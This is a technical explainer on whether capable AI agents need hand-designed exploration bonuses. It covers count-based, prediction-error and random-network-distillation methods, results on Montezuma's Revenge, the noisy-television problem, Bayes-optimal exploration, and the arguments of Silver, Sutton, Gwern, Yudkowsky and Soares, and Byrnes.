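# Whether capable AI agents need hand-designed exploration bonuses

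## What an exploration bonus is and why agents were given one

An exploration bonus is a reward that designers add to the reward for an agent's task. The agent earns it for reaching something new, surprising or informative, whether or not that helps with the task. It is also called an intrinsic reward or a curiosity term. Exploration bonuses come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Designers have used them mainly for tasks where that reward rarely changes.

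### Learning from reward

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up as a loop. At each step the environment is in some *state*, such as a particular arrangement of objects on a game screen. The agent chooses an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives every action a probability in every state. An *episode* is one complete run, such as a single game. The *extrinsic reward* is the reward for the task the designers want done.

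Training changes the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over a run. Designers usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now.

The agent learns only from the results of its own actions, not from worked examples, so it has to choose between exploiting what it already knows and exploring what it doesn't. Suppose a game has one corridor that reliably yields ten points and several doors that the agent has never opened. If the agent always takes the corridor, it never finds out whether a door leads to a hundred points, but if it keeps trying doors, it gives up points it could have collected in the corridor.

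### Why random action fails when reward is rare

The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent takes the action it currently rates highest, except that with a small probability it takes a random one. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) uses a probability of about 5 per cent on a collection of Atari 2600 games that became a standard test for such agents. If a random action brings a reward, training makes that action more likely. The method works as long as random actions often bring rewards.

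If a task gives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, an agent choosing at random succeeds once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) tries on average. Every failed try returns zero, so the agent can't learn from its failures which choices were better, and each further choice in the chain doubles the average number of tries needed. Epsilon-greedy can do worse than random choice. With two options and a 5 per cent exploration rate, the agent chooses the action it doesn't currently favour only 2.5 per cent of the time. If its favoured action is wrong at five of the 20 points, it succeeds about once in 150 million tries.

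The best-known real case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure from a series of trapped rooms. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to earn the first reward the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, descend another ladder, walk left, jump clear of an enemy, and climb one more ladder to a key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that uniformly random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps.

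The same effect appears in a simpler setting, a maze. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 only for reaching the far room. The agent never found the goal in any trial with that reward alone, but with a bonus added, it typically ended up reaching the goal every time. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports an equally large gap in a version of the task with a penalty. Agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, while agents with one reached it within the first few thousand. One of the bonuses was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty, so it cannot have worked just by cancelling the penalty out.

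### Three ways to compute a bonus

Most of these methods share one formula, which appears in its usual form in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × bonus

Designers typically set by hand the weight β, which is zero or larger. The learning algorithm can stay the same and maximize the new total. The methods differ in how they compute the bonus.

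The simplest kind of bonus depends on how many times the agent has visited a state. On the Nth visit the agent earns β/√N, which is β on the first visit, β/2 on the fourth and β/10 on the hundredth. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that uncertainty about a state shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus tracks how much the agent still has to learn there. In the 20-choice task, if each correct choice leads to a state the agent has not seen, the bonus draws the agent back to the furthest point it has reached, where it has only two options to try. It can then find the correct choices one at a time instead of guessing all 20 in a row. An agent that could return to that point without error would need at most 40 tries.

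Plain counting fails on video frames because the same frame rarely appears twice, so the counts stay near zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. A statistical model assigns a probability ρ to the current frame, trains on that frame once, and then assigns it a new probability ρ′. A large increase means the frame was unfamiliar. The pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the frame is treated as if it had been seen about twice, and if it rises only to 0.0201, about 196 times.

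A second family of bonuses rewards prediction error. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017), one network compresses each screen into a short list of features. It learns which features to keep by guessing, from two successive screens, which action the agent took between them, so training does not push it to keep details that the agent's actions do not affect. Another network predicts the next features from the current features and the chosen action. The bonus is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. The predictor then trains on the same transition, so transitions the agent has repeated many times produce only a small bonus.

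Random network distillation (RND) computes a bonus without predicting the future. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) use a network with fixed random weights to turn each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. They train a second network to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has visited, and the bonus is the second network's squared error. Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen.

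### What the bonuses did on Montezuma's Revenge

Before 2016 most published agents averaged close to zero on the game. Bellemare and colleagues added the pseudo-count bonus to DQN, a deep-learning agent that had done well on many other Atari games. After 50 million frames the agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, compared with two for the agent without it. Two years later RND passed the average human score of 4,753.

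| Bonus | Average score without it | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count on DQN (Bellemare and colleagues) | about 0 after 200 million frames | 3,439 after 100 million frames |
| RND (Burda and colleagues) | 2,497 | 8,152 |
| Error in predicting the next screen (Burda and colleagues) | 2,497 | 400 |

The 2018 agents trained for far longer, mostly on about two billion frames, so the rows are not directly comparable. The best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. It rarely managed the hardest part, which requires saving two keys for the last two doors when nearer doors offer an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus can handle exploration of short-term decisions but not plans coordinated over long stretches.

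Scores in the column without a bonus also rise, from zero to about 2,500, because the learning algorithms improved. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of the bonus from that of the learning algorithm by giving every bonus the same agent and the same 200 million frames. Bonuses still helped on Montezuma's Revenge, but the 2016 pseudo-count matched the newer ones, at about 5,000 points. On five of six hard-exploration games the bonuses did about as well as epsilon-greedy, and on easier games they typically lowered the score. The test somewhat disadvantaged RND, which ran with a tenth of its original training and without the other techniques from its paper. Even so, the results make Montezuma's Revenge look more like a special case than a typical one.

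### The noisy television

The score of 400 in the table is known to come from true randomness in the environment. Learning can't remove the prediction error this randomness causes, so the bonus never runs out. The usual example is a television showing static. Even an agent with a perfect model of its world would keep earning a bonus for watching it, equal on average to the randomness (the entropy) of the next image.

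Burda and colleagues added the television to a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after long training. Pathak and colleagues' features were meant to screen out irrelevant things, such as leaves moving in a breeze, but they did not prevent the slowdown because the agent itself was now changing the picture. In Montezuma's Revenge, the randomness came from the test software, which sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. The agent with the prediction bonus kept moving back and forth across the border between two rooms, unable to predict which room its next step would leave it in.

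RND was an attempt to solve this problem with a target network that always gives the same output for the same screen. It only partly works, since each burst of static is a new screen. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried the television with it and could watch at any time, and watching produced RND's highest bonuses. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared RND with an agent that had a goal to reach and no bonus. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television, but the television reduced success only modestly, by about 11 per cent for RND and 8 per cent for the other agent.

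Another remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in prediction error, because an agent's prediction error on static soon stops falling. The idea is old, but for a long time it took too much computation to use at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) is an attempt to make it practical.

Theory supports the view that it matters which quantity a bonus rewards. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse a machine with a display and an alarm that may never ring. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark, and playing with the display, which shows random digits and colours whose odds the agent already knows. They proved that agents choose the display if they perfectly maximize a surprise bonus, a count-based bonus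 over a long enough run, or empowerment, which is a bonus for influence over future observations. Agents rewarded for information about which world they are in choose to inspect, at every finite horizon. Since the proof assumes perfect optimization, more training or a better algorithm would not make agents with the other bonuses inspect the machine.

### Choosing the weight

Even a well-chosen bonus needs a weight, β, and the right value is hard to find. When Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned four bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge alone, the best weights ran from 0.0001 to 0.1. Part of that spread reflects the bonuses' different scales, but the range of weights that work for a single bonus can also be narrow. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, 0.03 was the best weight tested, and both network designs collapsed at 0.1. *Measuring Empowerment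 from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) found one task in which a weight of 10 worked best and 3 barely helped, and another in which every weight tested helped.

Too large a weight changes the best policy. Suppose the task offers a single reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and some harmless spot yields a bonus of 0.05 at every step that never shrinks. Staying there forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, so an agent that maximizes the total will stay and leave the task undone. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports a similar result in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. When β was too high, the agent stood still and collected bonuses for new patterns of traffic. With β at 0.05 it did worse than an agent with no bonus, and with β at 0.035 it did better.

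Chen, Hong and colleagues, in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, found the same split between games, with RND raising the score on Montezuma's Revenge and lowering it on James Bond. They also note that the best weight changes during training, because exploration is worth more before the agent has found any task reward than after. A common response is to shrink β on a schedule, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus that persists may pull the final policy away from the best one. Chen and colleagues instead train a second policy on task reward alone. Whenever the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than this second policy, their method puts more weight on the task. Across 61 Atari games, this gave more consistent results than a fixed weight, but it made the method more complex.

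### Four different things called exploration

The word "exploration" covers several mechanisms, and arguments about bonuses go wrong when they slide from one to another.

The formula above describes a bonus included in the reward. Designers choose a quantity such as novelty or surprise, and training pushes the agent to obtain more of it.

An exploration bonus is different from randomness in the choice of actions. Epsilon-greedy, for example, makes some actions random but leaves the reward unchanged. Many algorithms also include an entropy term, which favours policies that spread their probability over several actions. Bellemare and colleagues note that one popular algorithm, A3C, gives no sensible results without it. Designers add the entropy term to the quantity that training maximizes, as they do with a bonus, but it depends only on how varied the agent's choices are, not on what the agent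 finds by making them.

A search program outside the agent can also look for novelty. *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (2022) uses two such methods, novelty search and MAP-Elites, as comparisons. Both work on many candidate policies and look for ones that behave in new ways. Novelty search often measures the distance from a candidate's behaviour to the most similar behaviour seen before. The program uses that measure to select candidates, so the candidates themselves don't need a reward for novelty.

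Finally, an agent may seek information because it has worked out that the information will help. For example, an agent might face two doors, one hiding 10 points and the other nothing. A sign shows which is which, but reading it deducts 1 point. Guessing earns 5 points on average, and reading first earns 9. The *value of information* is the gain in expected future reward from learning something before acting. In this case it is 5 points, well above the 1-point deduction. An agent that maximizes task reward and plans one step ahead will read the sign without a bonus. Amin and colleagues call this deliberate exploration. Their category includes agents that keep explicit probabilities over possible environments and agents that learn to adapt from training on many earlier tasks.

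Both this planning and a well-aimed bonus count as directed exploration, in which the agent chooses actions for what they will reveal. Someone who saw an agent read the sign would have to check the reward used in training to tell which of the two had caused it. The dispute over hand-designed bonuses concerns only the bonus inside the reward, not the other three.

Safety researchers care about exploration bonuses because they reward an agent for behavior that its task does not. Burda and colleagues noticed that after their RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a deadly skull. If capable agents explore well without the bonus, designers can leave it out, which might also remove the incentive to take such risks. Does a capable agent need a hand-designed exploration bonus, or is the task reward enough to make it explore?

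## The case that reward alone makes a capable agent explore

The agent in front of the two doors needed no bonus to read the sign, because the information was worth more reward than the agent gave up to get it. The case against hand-designed bonuses is that the same reasoning applies to exploration in general, since the task reward already gives an agent a reason to explore if it can estimate what it would gain by learning something.

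### Beliefs as part of the state

The mathematical form of this argument is the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is the loop of states, actions and rewards described earlier, with the condition that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In the Bayes-adaptive version, the agent doesn't know at first what its actions will lead to, so it starts with a *prior*, a probability for each environment it might be in. It updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule after each observation. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the key step, merging the beliefs with the physical state into a single "hyperstate".

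Learning something now moves the agent from one state to another. A robot that stands in a corridor and doesn't know whether the door ahead is locked is in one hyperstate. Once it knows, it is in a different hyperstate, even if it hasn't moved, and it may be able to earn more reward from there. The reward for an action is the average over all the environments the agent still considers possible. As Amin and colleagues explain, the standard equations for finding the best policy still hold in this enlarged problem. The policy that solves them is *Bayes-optimal*, which means that no other policy earns more reward on average over the prior, even after subtracting the reward the agent gives up while it learns.

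*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses this set-up to define the value of information exactly. It is the highest expected return the agent could achieve from its current position given everything it has observed, minus the highest expected return from the same position given only its initial beliefs. Exploring an empty section of a maze has positive value because it leaves the agent a smaller area to search. Watching static has zero value unless the static helps the agent earn reward. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes more generally that optimal exploration removes only the uncertainty that limits future reward. A Bayes-optimal agent would therefore not stop to watch the noisy television that trapped the agents with a surprise bonus.

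### One safe arm and one unknown arm

A problem with two levers, or "arms", is enough to show the mechanism. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown arm gives the same reward on every pull, either 1 (with probability 0.4) or 0. The agent has T pulls in total.

Let V(T, b) be the highest expected total with T pulls left, when the agent gives probability b to the unknown arm being the good kind. Then

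V(T, b) = the larger of 0.5 + V(T − 1, b) and b × [1 + V(T − 1, 1)] + (1 − b) × V(T − 1, 0)

The first expression is for the safe arm, which gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the belief b unchanged. The second is for the unknown arm. Pulling it shows the agent whether the arm is good, so b becomes 1 or 0. The agent then keeps pulling that arm and gets 1 each time if it is good, or goes back to the safe arm for 0.5 each time if it is worthless. Information matters only because it lets the agent choose better afterward, since the equation has no separate reward for it.

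With b at 0.4, trying the unknown arm first earns an expected 0.4T + 0.6 × 0.5(T − 1), or 0.7T − 0.3, while staying with the safe arm earns 0.5T. If the agent has only one pull, it should choose the safe arm, which earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.4. With two pulls it should try the unknown arm first (1.1 against 1.0), and with 100 pulls the advantage is much larger (69.7 against 50). Trying the unknown arm lowers expected reward by 0.1 on the first pull and raises it by 0.2 on each later pull. After that first pull the agent has nothing left to learn, so exploration ends by itself.

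By contrast, an agent that uses the count-based bonus described earlier, with β set to 1, picks the arm with the highest score. An arm's score is its known payment plus 1/√N after N pulls of that arm. If the agent tries the unknown arm once and receives 0, that arm's bonus stays the same while the agent pulls the safe arm. The safe arm's bonus shrinks with each pull until the worthless arm has the higher score again.

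| Return to the worthless arm | Safe pulls so far | Score of worthless arm | Score of safe arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1.0000 | 0.9472 |
| Second | 24 | 0.7071 | 0.7041 |
| Third | 168 | 0.5774 | 0.5772 |
| Never again | any number | 0.5000 | above 0.5 |

Each return to the worthless arm loses 0.5 points, so the agent with the bonus loses 1.5 points more than the Bayes-optimal agent, out of about 500 over 1,000 pulls. This extra loss is bounded, at least at this weight. In general, the agent with the bonus pulls the worthless arm about 4β² times in total, which is four times when β is 1 and 400 times when β is 10.

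The agent keeps returning because a count measures how often it has tried an arm, not how much it still has to learn there. The fixed payments make this example unfavorable to the bonus, since a single pull reveals what an arm pays. If the unknown arm paid out at random, one zero would be weak evidence, and a Bayes-optimal agent might also try the arm again.

### What a bonus adds for an agent that already explores well

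The same framework explains why bonuses have helped real agents. Lidayan and colleagues point out that common reinforcement-learning algorithms ignore the value of information, so they misestimate the value of actions. At each step, the agent falls short by the difference between the true value of the best action and the true value of the action it picked. The expected sum of these differences over the run, with later ones discounted, is exactly the agent's expected loss compared with a Bayes-optimal agent. A bonus helps when it shifts some of these choices towards the better action, and on this account novelty is a rough substitute for the value of information.

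Lidayan and colleagues also prove that only one form of bonus leaves the best way of exploring unchanged in every problem. This form assigns a number, called the potential φ, to every possible history of observations. On each step, the agent receives a bonus of γ times the potential of its new history, minus the potential of its old one. Over a long run these bonuses cancel, apart from a constant that the agent's choices can't change, so they don't affect which way of exploring is best.

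A bonus therefore can't help an agent that already explores optimally. A bonus of the cancelling form doesn't change the agent's best policy, and a bonus of any other form makes a worse policy look best in at least one problem. But all agents so far are still learning, and Lidayan and colleagues use the theorem to design safer bonuses for them rather than concluding that designers should give up bonuses.

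### "Reward is enough"

The broadest version of the view comes from *Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper by the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. According to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), the paper hypothesizes that maximizing total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and its associated abilities. The reason, according to Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), is that even a simple goal, pursued in a complex environment, can require many different skills. Exploration would be one of those skills, and an agent would learn it because it increases reward.

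In *Scalar reward is not enough*, the best-known reply to *Reward is Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree that maximizing a single reward can produce learning, knowledge and imitation. They object to reducing every goal to one number, because some preferences don't fit, such as a rule that safety always comes first and speed matters only as a tie-breaker. They extend this objection to information-gathering. *Reward is Enough* notes that looking for information can have drawbacks, and Vamplew and colleagues answer that the trade-off between these drawbacks and the harm from a mistaken perception need not be linear or stay fixed over time. This is a problem with designing the reward, and it doesn't show that the agent also needs a bonus for novelty.

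They also argue that an agent that has only ever seen one reward has no basis for adapting if that reward changes substantially, which is harder to reconcile with the view. Such an agent may ignore facts that are useless for its current task but would be useful for a later one. The Bayes-adaptive answer is to include possible changes of task in the prior, so that broadly useful knowledge has value from the start. This works only if the prior covers the changes that occur.

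Silver and Sutton also credit exploration driven by optimism or curiosity with helping agents find new behaviours and avoid getting stuck in poor routines. Their proposal depends on a long horizon. They want agents to have a continuous stream of experience over months or years, so that a step with no immediate benefit can still be useful later. Most language models at the time dealt with short conversations and carried little from one to the next. In the example, this corresponds to a T close to 1, where trying the unknown arm is not worthwhile.

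Sutton later went further in a July 2026 talk, arguing that an agent should develop like an infant, from nothing but actions, observations and reward, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026). In his proposed design, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), the agent sets its own subproblems and learns a skill for bringing about each feature of the world that matters. Sutton conceded that nobody can build it yet. In this design, "reward alone" describes only what the designers supply, because the agent may also pursue many other targets it has chosen for itself.

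### When curiosity emerges and what can replace it

In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern starts from *Reward is Enough* and treats curiosity as something that certain agents learn in certain environments. Curiosity emerges under four conditions, and removing any one of them from the two-arm problem removes the reason to explore.

The environment must contain something the agent can't know in advance, but not be so unpredictable that learning is pointless. If the unknown arm's reward were redrawn before every pull, the agent would give up 0.1 in reward to try it and learn nothing about the next pull. The agent must also be able to turn what it learns into reward, which is why, in Gwern's example, plants are never curious. It must live long enough to make up the lost reward, which it can't do with only one pull. Finally, it needs memory so that it can use the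 result of its first pull in later ones.

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) gives a similar list of requirements: an environment with repeated structure, an agent with memory, and credit assignment over a long enough time. Gwern's list leaves out credit assignment, the part of training that works out which earlier actions led to a reward. An agent may live long enough to benefit from exploring and still not learn to do it if the training algorithm never connects the early trial with the later gain.

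Gwern also argues that an AI system may not need curiosity, because it can get the same knowledge more easily in other ways. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, whereas a robot cat can start with a copy of fully trained weights and adjust to its new body in seconds or minutes. Existing data, including the many videos of people trying foolish things, may already contain what the agent would have discovered, and training in simulation may cover the rest. A large fleet of robots that pool their experience will come across rare events without looking for them, and with so many robots, random actions may be enough.

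If all of that fails, Gwern suggests *posterior sampling*, in which each agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were certain. In the two-arm problem, an agent would draw "the unknown arm is good" with probability 0.4 and pull that arm. Otherwise it would stay with the safe arm. A single agent might wait several turns before trying the unknown arm, but among ten agents the chance that at least one tries it on the first turn is 99.4 per cent, and the others can use what it finds. The population learns even though no single agent is curious and each behaves, in Gwern's description, like a fanatic committed to one model of the world.

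Gwern calls posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, optimal for a population. *Emergent Exploration*, a blog post that also argues for exploration from reward alone, is more cautious. The method gives up Bayes-optimality, and the post says it can count as a hand-designed exploration mechanism. In the two-arm problem, it isn't optimal for a single agent because the agent may draw the hopeful hypothesis on its last pull, when it can no longer use what it learns. Still, posterior sampling adds nothing to the reward, so it isn't an exploration bonus in this report's sense.

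Human data and simulation weaken the case for a bonus, but they don't show that agents learn to explore. Humans did the exploring that produced the data. Designers had to decide what to vary in the simulations, and the agent still had to find good behaviour inside them. Gwern's strongest claim is that agents trained on many varied simulations, having learned to adapt as a Bayes-optimal agent would, might look curious to an observer while placing "zero intrinsic value on information". Experiments are needed to test whether training produces such agents.

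### Behaving curiously and caring about curiosity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion, starting from a different concern. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer people who expect a superintelligent AI to share human delight in discovery and therefore be good company for humans. Soares's central distinction is between behaving curiously and caring about curiosity. A capable AI has to notice and investigate what it doesn't understand, but it need not enjoy this or value knowledge for its own sake. This report uses *instrumental* curiosity to mean wanting information because it helps with something else, and *terminal* curiosity to mean wanting it as an end.

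Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would most likely decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, without needing a separate curiosity drive. They compare it to a chess player, who can protect pawns when that helps to win without being attached to them. Such an attachment would probably make the player worse. Similarly, they say, a human-style curiosity drive can distract an agent with useless puzzles.

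An obvious difficulty is that an agent that calculates the benefits of exploring would seem to miss some discoveries. Someone might notice an odd patch of dirt, dig for no particular reason, and find treasure, with no identifiable benefit beforehand to include in the calculation. One reply is that people have instincts about which oddities deserve attention, and that evolution shaped those instincts because they were useful. Another kind of mind could base a policy on past cases in which information turned out to be useful for unforeseen reasons. It might always investigate a strange squawk in the bathroom, but look into discoloured soil only when that takes little effort.

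This is a good answer for an agent with many past cases to draw on, but it is less convincing for one that is starting out and has no record of which oddities proved useful. Evolution needed a vast number of trials to give humans such a record. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, which they expect to generalize from far fewer examples, and their argument doesn't directly cover the weaker agents that a superintelligence would have to develop from.

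In their account, exploration also ends. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and never try anything new again. This is the two-arm solution on a large scale, and a mind that valued novelty for itself would not behave this way.

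Yudkowsky and Soares hedge the prediction by allowing that language models may end up with some instrumental strategies mixed into what they ultimately want, as happened with humans. In a footnote, they add that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. They consider it likely but not guaranteed that many such AIs would later replace these with a more efficient calculation.

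### From the ideal agent to a trained one

The main objection to all these arguments is that nobody can compute the ideal policy for a realistic problem. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* notes that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0 at random, each pull has four possible outcomes, so 20 pulls can produce about 1.1 trillion different histories. If each arm's odds are fixed, only the number of 1s and 0s from each arm matters, which leaves 1,771 cases. An agent that moves through rooms and sees video frames usually can't simplify its history this way.

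Approximate belief updates and planning may be good enough. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) accepts that the exact versions are generally intractable, and points to networks that learn to approximate them by training on many tasks. Some of these networks keep their beliefs implicitly in their memory, and others store them in an explicit list of numbers. The paper shares the theory's account of what a good agent would do, but its own method uses that list to compute an exploration bonus meant to help the agent learn to do it.

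Even an exact solution can do badly if its prior is wrong. In the two-arm problem, trying the unknown arm raises expected reward when T is larger than (1 − b)/b. An agent that gives the unknown arm a one-in-a-thousand chance of being good won't try it unless it has at least 1,000 pulls, and an agent that gives it no chance never will. If the arm is good, an agent that doesn't try it loses 0.5 on every pull and never finds out. The agent with the 1/√N bonus wastes some pulls because it tries both arms whatever its prior, but over any number of pulls it loses at most 2 points compared with always pulling the better arm.

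*Emergent Exploration* raises the same problem for AIXI, a theoretical model of an optimal reinforcement-learning agent with no exploration mechanism of its own. AIXI explores whenever its beliefs imply that exploring will lead to more reward, but it sometimes can't recover from a sufficiently bad prior. Even an agent with a good prior can miss a better option. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on an edible weed, with a 10 per cent chance that a bush nearby has better food. If the caterpillar discounts the future heavily, its best policy is to stay and eat, even if the bush has better food.

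*Emergent Exploration* argues that diverse tasks and long enough credit assignment can teach an agent to explore, even if it never plans explicitly. But the agent still has to reach such a policy during training, and the paper warns that it may never do so without some hand-designed exploration, such as an entropy term.

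## The case that agents still need a curiosity term

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works mainly on the algorithms of the brain, thinks developers will need a curiosity term to get past this starting problem. He agrees that a capable agent can seek information simply because it is useful, but his argument is about how an agent becomes capable in the first place. Other researchers, who study reward design, argue that the term can help an agent for its whole life, because real agents fall short of an ideal agent.

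### An agent that starts from nothing

Byrnes sets out his case in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts he revised in January 2026. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do things like invent technologies and carry out complex projects. He thinks an AGI that already knows a lot about the world and itself probably needs no curiosity drive. If it is trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, it looks for new information and surprises, much as a curious person would, because it has learned that this helps with inventing things.

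A system at the start of training doesn't know what a solar cell is, or that finding things out ever helps. The agent in the two-arm problem, by contrast, knew before its first pull that one try would reveal what the unknown arm paid, and that it could use the answer afterward. An agent without such knowledge can't work out the value of information, so Byrnes concludes that the reward itself has to push it towards the unfamiliar until it knows more.

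Byrnes takes the human brain as his model. By his account, more than 90 per cent of it, including the cortex, produces useless output at first and learns within a lifetime. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has inborn reactions and sends rewards to the part that learns. Byrnes counts curiosity among these inborn rewards. He tentatively includes it in the few that any general intelligence would need, unlike hunger or the social instincts.

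Evidence from psychology suggests that curiosity is inborn. Singh, Lewis and colleagues recount in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that hungry rats will under some conditions explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort. A learned reward also stops being motivating unless it keeps appearing with whatever it predicts, whereas the chance to explore stays motivating without this. But animals, unlike Gwern's robot cat, have to learn from scratch, so their inborn curiosity is only indirect evidence about what an AI system needs.

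Byrnes doesn't think curiosity would be enough by itself. A curious agent might spend eternity running Rule 110, a simple program that generates endlessly complex patterns, or studying the shapes of clouds, and never take an interest in people or technology. Rewarding learning progress, one of the proposed remedies for the noisy television problem, might not help, because Rule 110 always has another pattern to find. Byrnes therefore expects an AGI to also need, early on, a drive to pay attention to things such as human language.

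### Switching the drive off

Byrnes considers it plausible that developers could turn off an agent's curiosity without harming its abilities once the agent is intelligent enough to reflect on its own thinking. This would mean setting β to zero partway through training. He compares the later agent to a person who reads a mind-numbingly boring book, even though curiosity pushes them away from it, because it will help with something they badly want to do.

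A commenter objected that an AI without a curiosity drive might fail to update its decisions when the situation changes. While rescuing someone from a burning house, for instance, it might overlook a fire hose. Byrnes replied with an imaginary argument about chess. One person insists that a chess program needs an innate drive not to lose its queen. Another answers that if losing the queen is usually bad, the program can learn this from experience or see it by thinking ahead. Byrnes sides with the second person because DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess very well without such a drive.

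AlphaZero also learned chess from scratch, with a reward only for the result of each game. It could do this without special drives because reward in chess isn't rare. Every game ends, and even random players sometimes reach checkmate, so the program got useful feedback from the start. An agent that begins with no knowledge and is rewarded only for a better solar cell would get none. AlphaZero therefore doesn't show that beginners in general can do without special drives, which is a broader claim than Byrnes wants to make.

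Byrnes also expects developers to write the reward function by hand and include a curiosity term, because they will find that capability requires it. He describes evolution as a huge search over brain designs and reward functions together. He doubts that anyone will run a similar search to build an AGI, but strongly expects that it would also produce one with a curiosity term. He doesn't recommend including the term, since he thinks it makes an AI harder to align with human interests.

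Byrnes cites the work on Montezuma's Revenge as evidence that machine learning already depends on curiosity. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Ali Taïga and colleagues found that bonuses helped little on other hard-exploration games. His forecast that developers will find a curiosity term essential depends on bonuses working more widely than they have on Atari, though his argument about beginners does not.

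### Why language models may be a different case

A reader of the series asked whether designers could avoid the problem by starting with an already trained model. The reader imagined a language model playing a text-based game, with extra machinery that updates its weights according to simple rewards. Such an agent might have goals from the start and never need a reward for curiosity.

Byrnes answered that his own version of the idea was a plan for aligning brain-like AGI. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* describes how designers would activate a concept in the part of the system that has learned about the world, then connect that concept to the part that steers the system or judges its options. This is a way to give a goal to a system that already knows a lot, and it leaves open whether pretraining can replace curiosity as the source of that knowledge.

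His main predictions, though, are about brain-like AGI rather than language models. He defines it in *Reward Function Design* (2025) as AGI that works through techniques similar to those of the human brain, and he expects it to be a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he explains why he treats language models separately. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of a text, and the model then produces text by the same mechanism, so it can write whatever it has seen people write. Human brains work differently. People can predict exactly what someone else will say without feeling any urge to say it, and they imitate others only when they want to.

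Byrnes illustrates the difference with made-up numbers for a hard mathematical proof. A model with random weights might produce a correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on human or AI feedback to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement, which is close to his overall estimate that imitation explains 99 per cent of what language models can do.

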